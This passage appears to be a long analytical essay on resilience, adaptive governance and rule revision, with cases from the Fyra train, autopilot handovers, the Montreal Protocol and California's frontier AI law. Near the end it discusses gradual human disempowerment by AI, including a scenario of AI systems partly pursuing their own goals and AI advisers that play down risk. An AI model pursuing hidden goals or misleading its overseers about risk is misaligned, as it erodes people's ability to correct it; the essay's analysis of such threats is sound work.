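The three patterns are a useful checklist, but they are broad. Someone looking back at almost any organisational failure will find a late response, a failure to coordinate or an outdated belief, so finding one of the patterns after an accident is weak evidence for the theory.

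### A new train in the Netherlands and Belgium

*Graceful extensibility in asset management* (Moerman, Schraagen and colleagues, 2021) applied the theory to a real but small technological transition, the introduction of the Fyra V250, a high-speed train that Dutch and Belgian railways bought to connect Amsterdam with Brussels. The project took more than 11 years. The trains entered service on 9 December 2012, and the operators withdrew all of them on 17 January 2013, after ice had caused one to lose a base plate and others had kept breaking down.

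The railways had little experience of designing fast trains, so they signed a contract that left design and construction to the supplier. They meant to pass the risk to the supplier, but the contract also limited their chances to watch the work and notice problems early. The trains had to use a new European signalling system whose specifications were still changing, and the supplier delivered five years late. The Dutch authorising body did not inspect any of the trains itself and relied on another inspector, which had not seen all of them.

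The railways did add some capacity to respond, such as a helpdesk for drivers, extra staff on platforms and more reserve trains. But they had ended the old service between the two countries when the new one began, and had no alternative ready when the new service failed. Many of those involved seem to have believed that "everything becomes fluid under pressure", meaning that solutions would appear once people needed them.

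To test the theory, Moerman and colleagues broke its ten statements into 24 more specific patterns. They then collected reports, videos and internal memos, many of them connected with a parliamentary inquiry, and marked 430 relevant items. They narrowed these to 176 in a second pass and found 21 of the 24 patterns in them. Nearly half of the items concerned relations between organisations, such as the railway operators, the supplier and the track managers.

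The three patterns that Moerman and colleagues didn't find are the most central to the theory. Nobody in the project treated capacity for manoeuvre as a quantity, and nobody assessed risk by comparing the capacity left with future demands. They also found no evidence that people distinguished the capacity needed for normal work from that needed near saturation. They consider it understandable that nobody quantified capacity for manoeuvre, because it has no established measure, but they still recommend adopting it as a performance indicator.

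The 21 matches are weaker evidence than they seem, because several are statements that would hold in almost any large project, such as that organisations have limits or that new trains bring surprises. The mismatches are hard to interpret, since a supporter of the theory could say that the project failed because nobody tracked its capacity. Moerman and colleagues chose a known failure, compared it with only one theory and had one researcher do all the coding, and they acknowledge that this could have introduced confirmation bias. A fairer test would compare several introductions of new trains, some successful, and have people who didn't know the outcomes rate each project's capacity for manoeuvre.

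The case is more persuasive as a warning about timing, because the railways removed the old arrangement before they knew that the new one worked. The case also shows that continuing to operate isn't always safe. The study counts the withdrawal as a failure to adapt, but once part of a train's body had come off, stopping the service was the cautious choice.

### How strong the evidence is

Most of the evidence for resilience engineering consists of case studies like these. The largest group of attempts to measure resilience comes from healthcare. *Organizational resilience in healthcare*, a review of studies that measured or assessed the resilience of hospitals and other health facilities, started from 14,161 references and found 35 that qualified. Thirty-one of the 35 used quantitative measures, so resilience can be measured in some form. But 31 of the 35 dealt with acute shocks such as natural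 disasters, mass casualties and epidemics. Only four looked at everyday or long-lasting pressures, including changing demands and reorganised services, which are more like a technological transition.

Measuring resilience does not show that an organisation can increase it or that patients benefit. *Implementing resilience engineering for healthcare quality improvement using the CARE model*, a 2016 plan for a trial, reported no known earlier project that had studied resilience in several departments, designed changes from the results and put them into practice. A later review, *Learning tools used to translate resilience in healthcare into practice*, found few tools and small samples. The evaluations mostly reported how a tool was designed, how easy it was to use and how often people used it. *The application of resilience assessment grid in healthcare* (Safi, Thude and colleagues, 2022) describes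 the questionnaire based on Hollnagel's four abilities as increasingly popular, although its usefulness remains unclear.

Anyone who makes adaptive capacity the aim of a transition is therefore relying mainly on plausible mechanisms and well-studied failures. This doesn't show that the theory is wrong. Researchers can't easily run controlled trials of surprise, because the subjects usually know what is coming.

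### Whether anyone can recognise resilience beforehand

A sceptic could object that people call a system resilient or brittle only after seeing whether it survived. Resilience would then explain nothing and be useless as an aim, since nobody could tell whether a society was gaining or losing it until that society was tested.

Woods answers that the risk of saturation can be tracked while a system is still working. He says researchers have demonstrated capacity for manoeuvre in flight automation and in networks of digital services, and he recommends that designers of AI agents use it so that the agents adapt before they approach saturation.

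The flight research deals with the moment when an autopilot can no longer cope and a pilot has to take over. In a re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents that Woods summarises, difficulties in reconfiguring the automation could produce large, late handovers to the crew. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2019), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, asked whether remaining capacity could help time the handover. They measured the capacity of each control as

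c = 1 − |u|/u_max

where u is the current control input and u_max is its limit. A control that is using 30 per cent of its range has a capacity of 0.7, and one at its limit has none.

Fifteen people, one of them a pilot, sat at a screen with a joystick while a fault suddenly made a simulated aircraft harder to control. They were instructed to take over from the autopilot when they heard a sound, which played immediately, 1.1 seconds or 5.5 seconds after the fault. A model monitoring the remaining capacity would have detected the fault at 1.1 seconds. In the table, "jolt" means the increase in error from the ten seconds before the fault to the ten seconds after it.

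| When the pilot was told to take over | Jolt | Error over the rest of the flight | Overall capacity for manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 82 | 354 | 6.80 |
| After 1.1 seconds, based on capacity | 26 | 348 | 7.06 |
| After 5.5 seconds | 216 | 383 | 6.84 |
| Never (simulated autopilot alone) | not reported | 478 | 8.92 |

The capacity-based alert gave by far the smoothest handover, but over the rest of the flight it was not clearly better than an immediate alert. With a milder fault and only three subjects, the jolts were 209, 203 and 196, and no timing had a clear advantage.

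The autopilot that never handed over control kept the most capacity and flew worst. Eraslan and colleagues explain that it failed to use the controls effectively against the fault. Unused capacity is therefore not valuable in itself. A government that made unused capacity a target could meet it by stockpiling money and staff and never using them, even when people needed them.

In a second experiment, ten of the subjects supervised the autopilot of a simulated fighter whose controls had lost most of their effect. They could set it to follow its commands less closely to keep the controls away from their limits. The supervised aircraft did better than three autopilots working alone, two of which failed to respond to a second fault. Giving up some performance early had left enough control to deal with that fault. But the subjects had practised on similar faults and learned which settings suited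 them, so this was closer to a rehearsed emergency than to a surprise.

These experiments answer part of the objection by showing that people can see how close they are to a known limit before anything fails. But a society has no single u_max, which is also a problem for anyone who tries to score a country's resilience to AI. The risk of saturation also depends on future demands as well as remaining capacity, and in a real surprise nobody knows what those demands will be. Planners can still track signs of how much reserve is left, such as how many trained people are free, how long it would take to bring in others and whether ordinary work is taking more effort than before. A steady decline in reserves is a warning even if nobody can name the event that will require them.

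### Why organisations cut their reserves

Even a measurable reserve is hard to defend. Woods argues that organisations under pressure to produce more tend to weaken the resources that let them stretch, often without noticing. When staff make up for a missing colleague, results stay good and the cut looks harmless, which makes another cut easier. The space station programme risked losing its experts to retirement and rapid turnover. During the Fyra project, the Belgian operator concentrated on reducing costs even when performance was close to saturation.

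The harm from a cut can grow much faster than the saving. Suppose an emergency department has 20 places and patients arrive independently of one another, so the number who need a place at any moment follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for such counts.

| Average number of patients | Places left over on average | Chance that more than 20 patients need a place |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 1% |
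| 14 | 6 | 5% |
| 16 | 4 | 13% |
| 18 | 2 | 27% |

Going from 12 patients to 16 makes the department a third more productive but an overflow about 11 times as likely. The figures include only ordinary variation and exclude the added risk from a major accident or an epidemic. The theory of graceful extensibility doesn't determine which row is right. Eight empty places cost money that could pay for treatment elsewhere, and the best number depends on how much harm an overflow does.

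It also depends on who suffers that harm. A full emergency department can send ambulances to other hospitals, so it keeps the savings from a small reserve while its neighbours deal with the overflow. Some regions therefore don't allow emergency departments to turn ambulances away.

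## Adaptive governance and rules that are meant to change

A ban on turning ambulances away may turn out to be a bad rule. Somebody then has to notice, have the authority to change it and persuade hospitals to follow the new version. Adaptive governance includes this process from the start, with many bodies monitoring results and revising the rules as they learn.

Adaptive management is narrower, and its practitioners treat a policy as an experiment. They write down rival predictions, act, measure what happens and shift their confidence towards the prediction that did best. Johnson and Pine describe a rare long-running example in *Governing for Learning*. Officials in the United States have revised the rules for hunting ducks and other waterfowl in this way every year since 1995.

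Suppose two equally credible models predict 10 million and 8 million ducks next spring, each with a typical error of 1 million. If observers then count 8.5 million, the second model becomes about 2.7 times as credible as the first under Bayes' theorem. Its weight rises from 50 to 73 per cent, and the next season's rules move towards those derived from that model.

This calculation cannot determine the aim of the rules. The waterfowl managers first aimed for the largest sustainable harvest, but came to realise that hunters cared more about taking part and enjoying the hunt. Choosing between such aims is a matter of governance. Dietz, Ostrom and Stern (2003), in *The Struggle to Govern the Commons*, preferred that word to "management" because people with different values, interests and power have to reconcile their conflicts, and nobody fully controls the result.

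### What the approach needs and what it protects

Dietz and colleagues reviewed research on how people share fisheries, forests and other common resources, and listed five conditions that make effective governance easier. The second column of the table compares each condition with the circumstances of a rapid technological transition.

| Condition | In a rapid technological transition |
|---|---|
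| People can monitor the resource and its use cheaply | New uses may spread before anyone measures them |
| Resources, users, technology and society change at a moderate rate | Change is fast by definition |
| People meet often and have reason to trust one another | Developers and the people they affect may never meet |
| Users can keep outsiders out at low cost | Newcomers can often copy the technology |
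| Users support monitoring and enforcement | Firms may fear exposing their secrets |

Few places meet all five conditions, and Dietz and colleagues suggest strategies for those that don't. Scientists, users and the public should examine the evidence together. Institutions should overlap at several levels, and governments should combine different kinds of rule, because several kinds may be harder to evade than one.

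In *Adaptive Governance of Social-Ecological Systems*, Folke and colleagues (2005) concentrate on crises. They emphasise leaders who build trust, "bridging organisations" that make cooperation easier, and laws that give local networks room to organise themselves. In *Adapting and Transforming*, Armitage and Plummer (2010) summarise this advice as four principles: build knowledge of the ecosystem, combine different kinds of knowledge and learn by adaptive management, support flexible institutions at several levels, and prepare for the unpredictable.

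Adaptive governance tries to preserve the ability to notice errors and correct them legitimately, even if particular rules or the bodies that make them have to be given up. Legitimacy matters partly because people evade rules they don't accept. In Maine, lobster fishers helped shape the limits on their own catch and largely obeyed them. Fishers of cod and similar species complied poorly with rules that were imposed from above and based on models they did not believe. Dietz and colleagues think the lobster rules probably saved that fishery, though they don't credit the rules with the sharp rise in catches after 1986.

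### Learning too late

David Collingridge described the main difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, jobs, factories and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. His example was a British royal commission on the motor car in the early 1900s, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

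One reply is to look further ahead. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten, in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013), recommend that researchers explore possible consequences with the public early and adjust their research in response. This may catch some problems, but the royal commission was also looking ahead.

Collingridge preferred to accept ignorance and keep decisions easy to correct. A city that is unsure where people will live in 20 years could run buses before it lays tram lines, because it can move a bus route in a week. If trams would have been better from the start, the city may be worse off for waiting. The strategy is also hard to follow alone, since a rival that commits fully to a technology may gain an advantage before the technology's drawbacks appear.

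The dilemma is less severe when people can replace a technology without losing what it does for them. The best-known example is the worldwide phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs).

### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere, which protects life from ultraviolet light. CFCs had by then been in use for about 40 years, first in refrigerators and later in aerosol sprays. A worldwide industry depended on them, so by Collingridge's reasoning the warning came late. Even so, countries replaced CFCs, and households could still have refrigerators.

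The treaty that governs this transition, the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, was signed in September 1987. It originally limited most countries' consumption of the main CFCs to half its 1986 level from mid-1998. Under those terms, the amount of ozone-destroying chlorine in the upper atmosphere would have kept rising. The treaty succeeded because the countries that had joined it kept changing it.

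Article 6 of UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* requires the parties to assess the control measures at least every four years from 1990. Expert panels report on the state of the atmosphere, the effects of ozone loss, and the availability and cost of substitutes. Any party can then propose an adjustment to the measures, which the secretariat circulates at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others.

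An adjustment to the Montreal Protocol binds every party, including any that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* records that an adjustment normally takes effect six months after the treaty's depositary sends out the decision. The parties used this procedure to tighten the limits on CFCs twice in five years.

| Meeting | Limit on the main CFCs in developed countries |
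|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | half the 1986 level from mid-1998 |
| London, 1990 | none from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | none from 1996, apart from essential uses |

The London adjustments to the Montreal Protocol, adopted on 29 June 1990, came into force about eight months later, on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). A later set, adopted in Vienna on 7 December 1995, also took about eight months, coming into force for most of the substances concerned on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1996).

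Adding a new group of chemicals is slower because it requires an amendment, which binds only countries that ratify it. Manufacturers had replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. The parties used the same treaty to address this new problem, agreeing to cut HFCs in the Kigali Amendment of October 2016. The amendment came into force in January 2019, and the United States ratified it only in 2022. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that it will avoid 0.3 to 0.5 degrees Celsius of warming by 2100.

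The measured results are good. Before 1987, concentrations of the main ozone-destroying gases were rising faster than carbon dioxide, but Dietz and colleagues reported in 2003 that these concentrations seemed to have stabilised. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) estimates that the Antarctic ozone hole of 2025 was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone at its worst, 27 per cent less than the average for 1990 to 2010.

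A single year's ozone hole can be misleading, however. The next hole was the largest in a decade and covered 10.5 million square miles on 18 September, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). The American atmospheric agency NOAA (2026) attributed the greater ozone loss to weather and considered the long-term recovery still on track. A treaty that adjusted its limits after each year's hole would mostly be responding to Antarctic wind and temperature.

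The Montreal Protocol is strong evidence for revisable rules, because its original fixed limit would have failed, but it is weaker evidence that the same procedure would work elsewhere. A few companies made most CFCs, and substitutes arrived quickly. The damage built up over decades, so a review every four years was fast enough. Countries have met regularly about greenhouse gases since the 1990s, but Dietz and colleagues found in 2003 that those efforts had not yet affected concentrations.

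### How often people learn from their policies

Opinions of adaptive management vary widely. *Adaptive management where are we now* quotes one group of researchers who say it is increasingly adopted and another who report high failure rates.

In *Is adaptive management helping to solve fisheries problems?* (2007), the fisheries scientist Carl Walters, who helped develop the method, considered about 100 attempts to use it. Most never led to an experimental programme, and the few that did had serious problems with monitoring. Walters attributed these failures to a lack of money for monitoring, decision-makers who would not admit uncertainty, and a shortage of people willing to do the hard work of leading such a programme.

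In *Adaptive management of biological systems*, Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013) searched the scientific literature on ecology, fisheries, forestry and conservation and applied increasingly strict tests.

| Stage of the search | Number |
|---|---|
| Articles that mentioned adaptive management | 1,336 |
| Articles that emphasised it | 316 |
| Articles that claimed to carry it out | 61 |
| Separate projects described in those articles | 54 |
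| Projects with quantitative results | 27 |
| Projects that compared results with an explicit model of the system | 13 |

About a quarter of the projects that claimed to be adaptive, 13 in all, passed the last test. Even these varied greatly, and they lasted from 2 to 25 years. The true number may be higher, since Westgate and colleagues counted only published work in English and found another 58 articles about projects that were just starting. Managers can also learn something without following the full method. The counts show how rarely people practised the method they described, but they don't measure how ecosystems fared in the other projects.

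Johnson and Pine argue that such failures are predictable. An official who admits uncertainty invites criticism, and one who changes course seems to admit a mistake, while bureaucracies tend to reward consistency. Johnson and Pine would therefore reward officials for revising policies in response to evidence, and fund monitoring from a stable budget.

They also limit the method to decisions that recur, that managers have a fair amount of control over, and that involve uncertainty research can reduce. This is a serious restriction for a technological transition, which as a whole happens only once. Duck managers get a new season every year, but a country that lets a skill die out cannot go back and choose differently. Governments can create some repetition by introducing a technology in a few hospitals or regions first and comparing them with the rest, but this works only for effects that appear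 before the rest have to decide.

### What monitoring can miss

Even well-funded monitoring can measure the wrong thing. In the 1980s Canadian scientists believed that stocks of northern cod were recovering, so the government set generous catch limits and subsidised new boats. The scientists had treated several distinct populations as one and relied on catches from offshore fleets. Inshore fishers were catching smaller and smaller fish and doubted the estimates, but officials ignored them. The stock collapsed, and the government closed the fishery. More data of the same kind would not have helped much, because the inshore fishers had the missing information and no effective way to challenge the official view.

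Monitoring has worked better under the ozone treaty. Montzka and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018) that emissions of this banned gas had risen since 2012. In 2019, Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell quickly. Monitoring had exposed cheating that official production figures did not show, but the first report came about six years after emissions began to rise, and there were too few stations to locate the rest of the increase.

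That network is now shrinking. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track the long-term recovery is disappearing. Success may encourage such cuts, as it did in Holling and Meffe's account of agencies that stopped monitoring forests they thought they had under control.

Monitoring has also revealed a gap in the treaty that the parties have not closed. The treaty exempts chemicals that factories use up as raw material, or feedstock, for other products, because its drafters expected very little to escape, but measured emissions are larger than they expected. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports new research suggesting that feedstock emissions and space debris could delay the recovery of the ozone layer by up to a decade. The decision whether to tighten the exemption will test the parties' ability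 to correct errors after public attention has moved on.

### Slowing recovery as a warning sign

A system recovers from disturbances more and more slowly as it nears the edge of its basin of attraction. This critical slowing down might warn a regulator before any damage is visible. If a system recovers from small disturbances at a rate k, a fraction exp(−kt) of a disturbance remains after a time t. Under continuing random shocks, this is also the correlation between successive measurements taken a time t apart, called lag-one autocorrelation. As recovery slows, this correlation rises, and so does the variance, which measures how widely the system fluctuates.

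| Recovery rate k | Return time 1/k | Lag-one autocorrelation, t = 1 | Variance, compared with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.61 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.82 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.90 | 10 |

This method is attractive because nobody has to know where the threshold is. *Reversal of a cyanobacterial bloom in response to early warnings* (Pace et al., 2017) reports a test on a whole lake. The researchers slowly added fertiliser and stopped when the warning signs crossed limits they had set in advance. The algae soon declined, while a second lake, which they continued to fertilise, had a large bloom. But the researchers knew what was causing the danger and could stop it, which is rarely true of a society.

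The signs are also hard to detect in short records. Suppose recovery slows from k = 1 to k = 0.5, and a regulator compares 20 yearly measurements from before the change with 20 from after it. The autocorrelation should rise by 0.24, but the typical sampling error in that difference is about 0.27, so the regulator could easily see no change or a fall. With 200 measurements in each period, the error shrinks to about 0.09.

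In *Do early warning indicators consistently predict nonlinear change in long-term ecological data?* (2016), Burthe and colleagues checked 126 long records of plants and animals in seas and fresh water to see whether rising autocorrelation, a warning sign, went with a turning point in a population's numbers. It did in 13 per cent of cases. In 47 per cent there was a warning but no turning point, and in 40 per cent a turning point but no warning. So only about one warning in five was right, and about three-quarters of the turning points came without warning. The test may be too harsh, because the theory predicts slowing only before certain kinds of threshold, and some of the turning points may have been of other kinds.

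Some of the favourable evidence has the opposite bias, because researchers often look for warning signs in the records of systems they know collapsed. In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings simulated systems that had collapsed purely by chance, without approaching a threshold, and found that these also showed the signs unusually often.

Slowing recovery is therefore a reason to investigate or take a modest precaution, but it is a poor trigger for a major policy change. Its absence does not prove that a system is safe.

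### Capture and certainty

Rules that can change give powerful groups repeated chances to weaken them. Dietz and colleagues acknowledge that some users can reshape rules in their own interest, and this has happened under the ozone treaty. Developed countries had agreed to stop using the pesticide methyl bromide by 2005, except for critical uses. For that year, the parties granted the United States exemptions equal to about 37 per cent of its 1991 level, mostly for farming.

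Fixed rules also have this problem, and an industry that captures one may benefit for decades. The methyl bromide exemptions at least had to pass expert review and get other countries' approval, and users had to justify them again for later years. The exemptions shrank over the following decade. Networks of officials, scientists and firms can be harder to hold to account than a treaty meeting, because voters can't remove a network the way they can remove a minister. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Insight #3 Adaptive governance* (2016) notes that such networks can build legitimacy and accountability in different ways, so each network has to show how it has done this.

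Rules that can change make returns less certain, which can deter investment. Suppose a factory costs 100 units and would earn 15 a year for ten years, or 150 in total. If there is a 10 per cent chance before each year that a rule change will close it for good, its expected earnings fall to about 88, and it is no longer worth building. A promise not to close it in the first five years raises expected earnings to about 130, which makes the investment worthwhile again.

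Advance notice can therefore restore much of the certainty that changeable rules remove. CFC makers did not know in 1987 what the limits would be in 1996, but they knew how the parties could change them and how much warning they would get. But a harmful factory would also be protected from new rules for five years. Long notice suits slow damage like ozone loss, but it would be dangerous where harm can double within months.

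### A California law on advanced AI

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in September 2025, includes a procedure for its own revision. It covers developers who train AI models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, including publishing how they manage catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state.

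The amount of computing is an imperfect sign of danger and may become a worse one as developers learn to get more capability from less computing. The law therefore requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of who and what the law covers. The department must consider, among other things, whether developers could tell before training a model that the law would apply to it. This preserves some of the certainty that developers would otherwise lose when the threshold changes.

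Unlike the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the department can only recommend changes to the definitions. The legislature must pass another law to make them, which keeps the decision with elected politicians but slows it. The first deadline had not arrived by early December 2026, so the procedure was still untested.

California has tried adaptive law before. Its Marine Life Protection Act required an adaptive approach to evaluating marine protected areas, and many interested groups helped choose the sites. Walters writes in *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes* that there was little commitment to monitoring to show which areas, if any, were doing any good. The AI law's incident reports could supply some of the evidence its annual review needs, provided companies notice and report their own failures.

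## What a transition should preserve if the old state will not return

A dictatorship can also monitor results and revise its rules as it learns. After an uprising it may recruit more informers, raise soldiers' pay and shut the newspaper that encouraged the protests, which makes the next uprising less likely to succeed. Poverty can also sustain itself. A family that sells its ox to survive a drought ploughs less land the following year, harvests less, and has nothing left to sell when the next drought comes. The dictatorship has plenty of adaptive capacity, and the family's poverty has a wide basin of attraction, but neither fact is a reason to preserve them.

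### Resilience of what, to what and for whom

Nobody can say how resilient something is without naming both the system and the disturbance. A town where everyone pays by phone is resilient to bank robberies but not to power cuts. This is why Carpenter, Walker and colleagues (2001) subtitled *From Metaphor to Measurement*, their paper on ecological resilience, "Resilience of What to What?"

Who benefits from resilience also matters. A firm that survives a recession by dismissing its newest staff has been resilient for its shareholders and longer-serving employees, but its recovery left the people it dismissed worse off.

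Dornelles, Boyd and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards a bridging concept for undesirable resilience in social-ecological systems* that most research still aims to build or strengthen resilience. They think researchers have neglected the task of weakening it in unsustainable systems.

One reply is that resilience was never meant to be a goal. An Encyclopedia.pub entry attributes to Nelson and colleagues the view that, ecologically, no state is presumed better than another, so people have to judge a state by their own aims. *Resilience reconciled*, by Allen, Angeler and colleagues, offers another reply. It argues that the competing concepts of resilience are compatible and that the core theory helps people deal with problems of sustainability. That may answer critics who find the field confused, but it doesn't answer the objection about dictatorships, because two people can agree on how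 resilient a regime is and still disagree about whether to strengthen it.

### Coping and transforming

The choice of what to preserve also affects how a society spends its money. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose a way to measure how well a country could handle attacks that use advanced AI. They draw on research that distinguishes coping capacity, the short-term ability to absorb a shock and recover, from adaptive capacity and transformability. They acknowledge a tension between these capacities, since coping preserves a system's structure while the other two may require changing it.

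In a recession, a government can subsidize wages so that firms keep their staff, which works well if demand returns. If software has permanently replaced the jobs, each month of subsidy delays retraining and uses up money that could have paid for it. But replacing an old system too early is also risky, as the Dutch and Belgian railways found when they ended their old service before the new trains had proved reliable.

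Gandhi and colleagues tried their framework on Australia, using public data on areas such as health security and cyber defences. They found specific gaps, including in medical stockpiles, but they couldn't easily tell whether the country was resilient enough, because nobody had defined an ideal level and they had no comparable scores for other countries. A military government with full warehouses and a large emergency service might score well on coping capacity. Its lack of democracy would count as a vulnerability, but only because the framework's designers had decided that democracy matters.

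### Four candidates

If the old state will not return, a transition has to be judged by whether it preserves something else. Four candidates are essential functions, people's power to correct mistakes, a diversity of institutions and open options.

Essential functions are the easiest to justify preserving, because nearly everyone wants food, electricity and medical care to continue, and officials can measure whether they do. But imagine that a cyberattack shuts down a country's power grid and banks, and the army takes over. Within a month the lights are on, the shops are full and the hospitals are working better than before. Every material function has recovered, but the generals now control the courts and the elections, and nobody can remove them.

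One could add a way of removing bad rulers to the list of functions. It differs from the others because people use it to protect the rest. Without it, patients will have no way to stop the generals if they later let the hospitals decay.

A standard based on people's power to correct mistakes requires that they can find out what is going wrong, say so and replace the rules or the rulers. This directly excludes the generals. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes a case that is harder for the standard to handle. Rulers with very advanced technology might design the next generation, human or artificial, to approve of them. They would not need to rig elections, because no one would want a different result. The standard therefore has to cover how people form their opinions as well as whether they can act on them. It also does not protect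 against mistakes that cannot be corrected, and a majority could use its power to oppress a minority.

Plural institutions, such as independent courts, rival firms and many separate countries, let people compare results, and some can carry on when others fail. MacAskill thinks competition between them is one of the forces that have kept societies changing. But having many countries does not guarantee plural institutions within each one. If military technology made defence much easier than attack, the world might contain a hundred countries whose rulers were all safe from invasion and from their own subjects.

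The case for keeping options open is that later generations will know more and may want different things. However, some options are worth closing. Eradicating smallpox closed one, and few people regret that. A treaty that reliably prevented two countries from attacking each other would also reduce their options, and both might be glad of it. The valuable options are mostly those that would let people undo a mistake, so the case for keeping options open depends on the power to correct mistakes.

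These cases most strongly support preserving the power to correct mistakes, but preserving that power alone isn't enough. Hungry people have little time to hold a government to account, and voters learn little about its failures if it owns every newspaper. Essential functions and plural institutions are valuable partly because they keep correction possible.

### Losing influence without a shock

The generals took power on a particular day, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society without a coup, an AI rebellion or a sudden jump in what AI can do.

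Kulveit and colleagues begin with two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and the systems depend on people's work. Wages and other payments for labour have stayed at around 60 per cent of American output for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70 per cent. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so even a dictator has some reason to keep people healthy and educated and to avoid provoking the army. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to underestimate because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

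If AI can do nearly all the work better or more cheaply, firms and governments no longer depend on people to do it. A firm that insists on human decisions loses business to one that doesn't, and a government that relies on human officials falls behind its rivals. Firms that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying for fewer restrictions, so each change makes the next more likely.

Remedies can move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can still buy food, but they now rely on income from a state that no longer depends on them.

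Prosperity could hide people's loss of control over the economy. Suppose output grows from 100 to 2,000 while the share that people direct falls from 95 to 10 per cent. People then direct 200 units instead of 95 and feel richer, but AI systems direct nine-tenths of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if people struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. In their simplified model, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so a government that tracked wages would see them rise until late in the process.

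The process might start before AI replaces anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams win through greater efficiency but let the AI shape their judgements, important work could come to reflect values that people working alone would not have chosen.

A government that aimed only at quick recovery would see nothing wrong with this loss of influence, since there would be no disturbance to recover from. The situation resembles that of the clear lake, which can absorb less and less disturbance as phosphorus builds up in the soil. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the loss is permanent only if people have also lost every realistic way to regain their influence.

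The main historical evidence comes from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens' work. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, claims that such states have left most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money has paid for extensive public services, though citizens have little power over their rulers. Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, but it was already one when it found oil. Its example supports the paper's main recommendation that governments act before their incentives change.

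Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring the loss directly, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. They also suggest limits on what AI may own or decide, taxes on AI revenue, and faster, more representative democratic procedures. They expect the limits to be stopgaps, because firms and countries would gain by evading them. They also say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

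### Replies to the argument

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. People who fear for their jobs or freedom may organise, and conflict could slow or reverse the spread of AI. This is a good reason not to treat the decline as inevitable, though Jedlička shows only that resistance is likely, not that it would succeed. The objection is less fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider whether states, markets and culture could restrain one another, and argue that each could instead be used to weaken the others.

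In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen asks when humans were ever in control and sees no reason to expect AI systems to collude against them. He expects AI to be fairly decentralised, with lasting checks and balances. But gradual disempowerment can happen without collusion, through firms and governments each responding to competition. It also assumes only that people's usefulness limited how badly their institutions could treat them, not that people ever steered society well.

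Tom Davidson replies in more detail in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*. He argues that if wages disappear, income will go to whoever owns capital, and by default the owners will be human. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those wages heavily. People with money would still decide which films, friends and ideas succeed, and those who chose harmful ones would visibly do badly. The heads of the leading states and AI companies are few enough to coordinate, and truthful AI advisers could warn them if they were about to lose control.

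If AI systems reliably pursue what their owners want, Davidson thinks the more likely danger is that a small elite ends up with nearly all the power. He guesses that every human losing power despite reliable AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by unreliable AI. He also thinks handing decisions to a trustworthy AI could increase people's effective control, much as a good lawyer can.

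Davidson then makes the best version of the argument he can and finds it more convincing than he expected. In this version, about 20 companies and several blocs of countries compete. People gain an advantage by using AI systems that partly pursue goals of their own, and they adopt beliefs that excuse this. Most of them then prefer AI advisers that play down the risk.

The disagreement between Davidson and Kulveit et al. matters less to most people than it seems, because whether power passes to AI systems or to a few hundred owners, nearly everyone else loses the ability to correct mistakes.

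Timing matters more to what governments should do now. Davidson argues that a gradual problem leaves time to understand it and respond, perhaps with AI's help. Kulveit and colleagues reply, in effect, that this problem damages the ability to respond. This is a severe form of Collingridge's dilemma, because people may understand the harm only after they have lost the power to stop it. Governments can reasonably wait to act on harms that leave elections, courts and a free press intact, but not on harms to those institutions.

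### How an arrangement could become permanent

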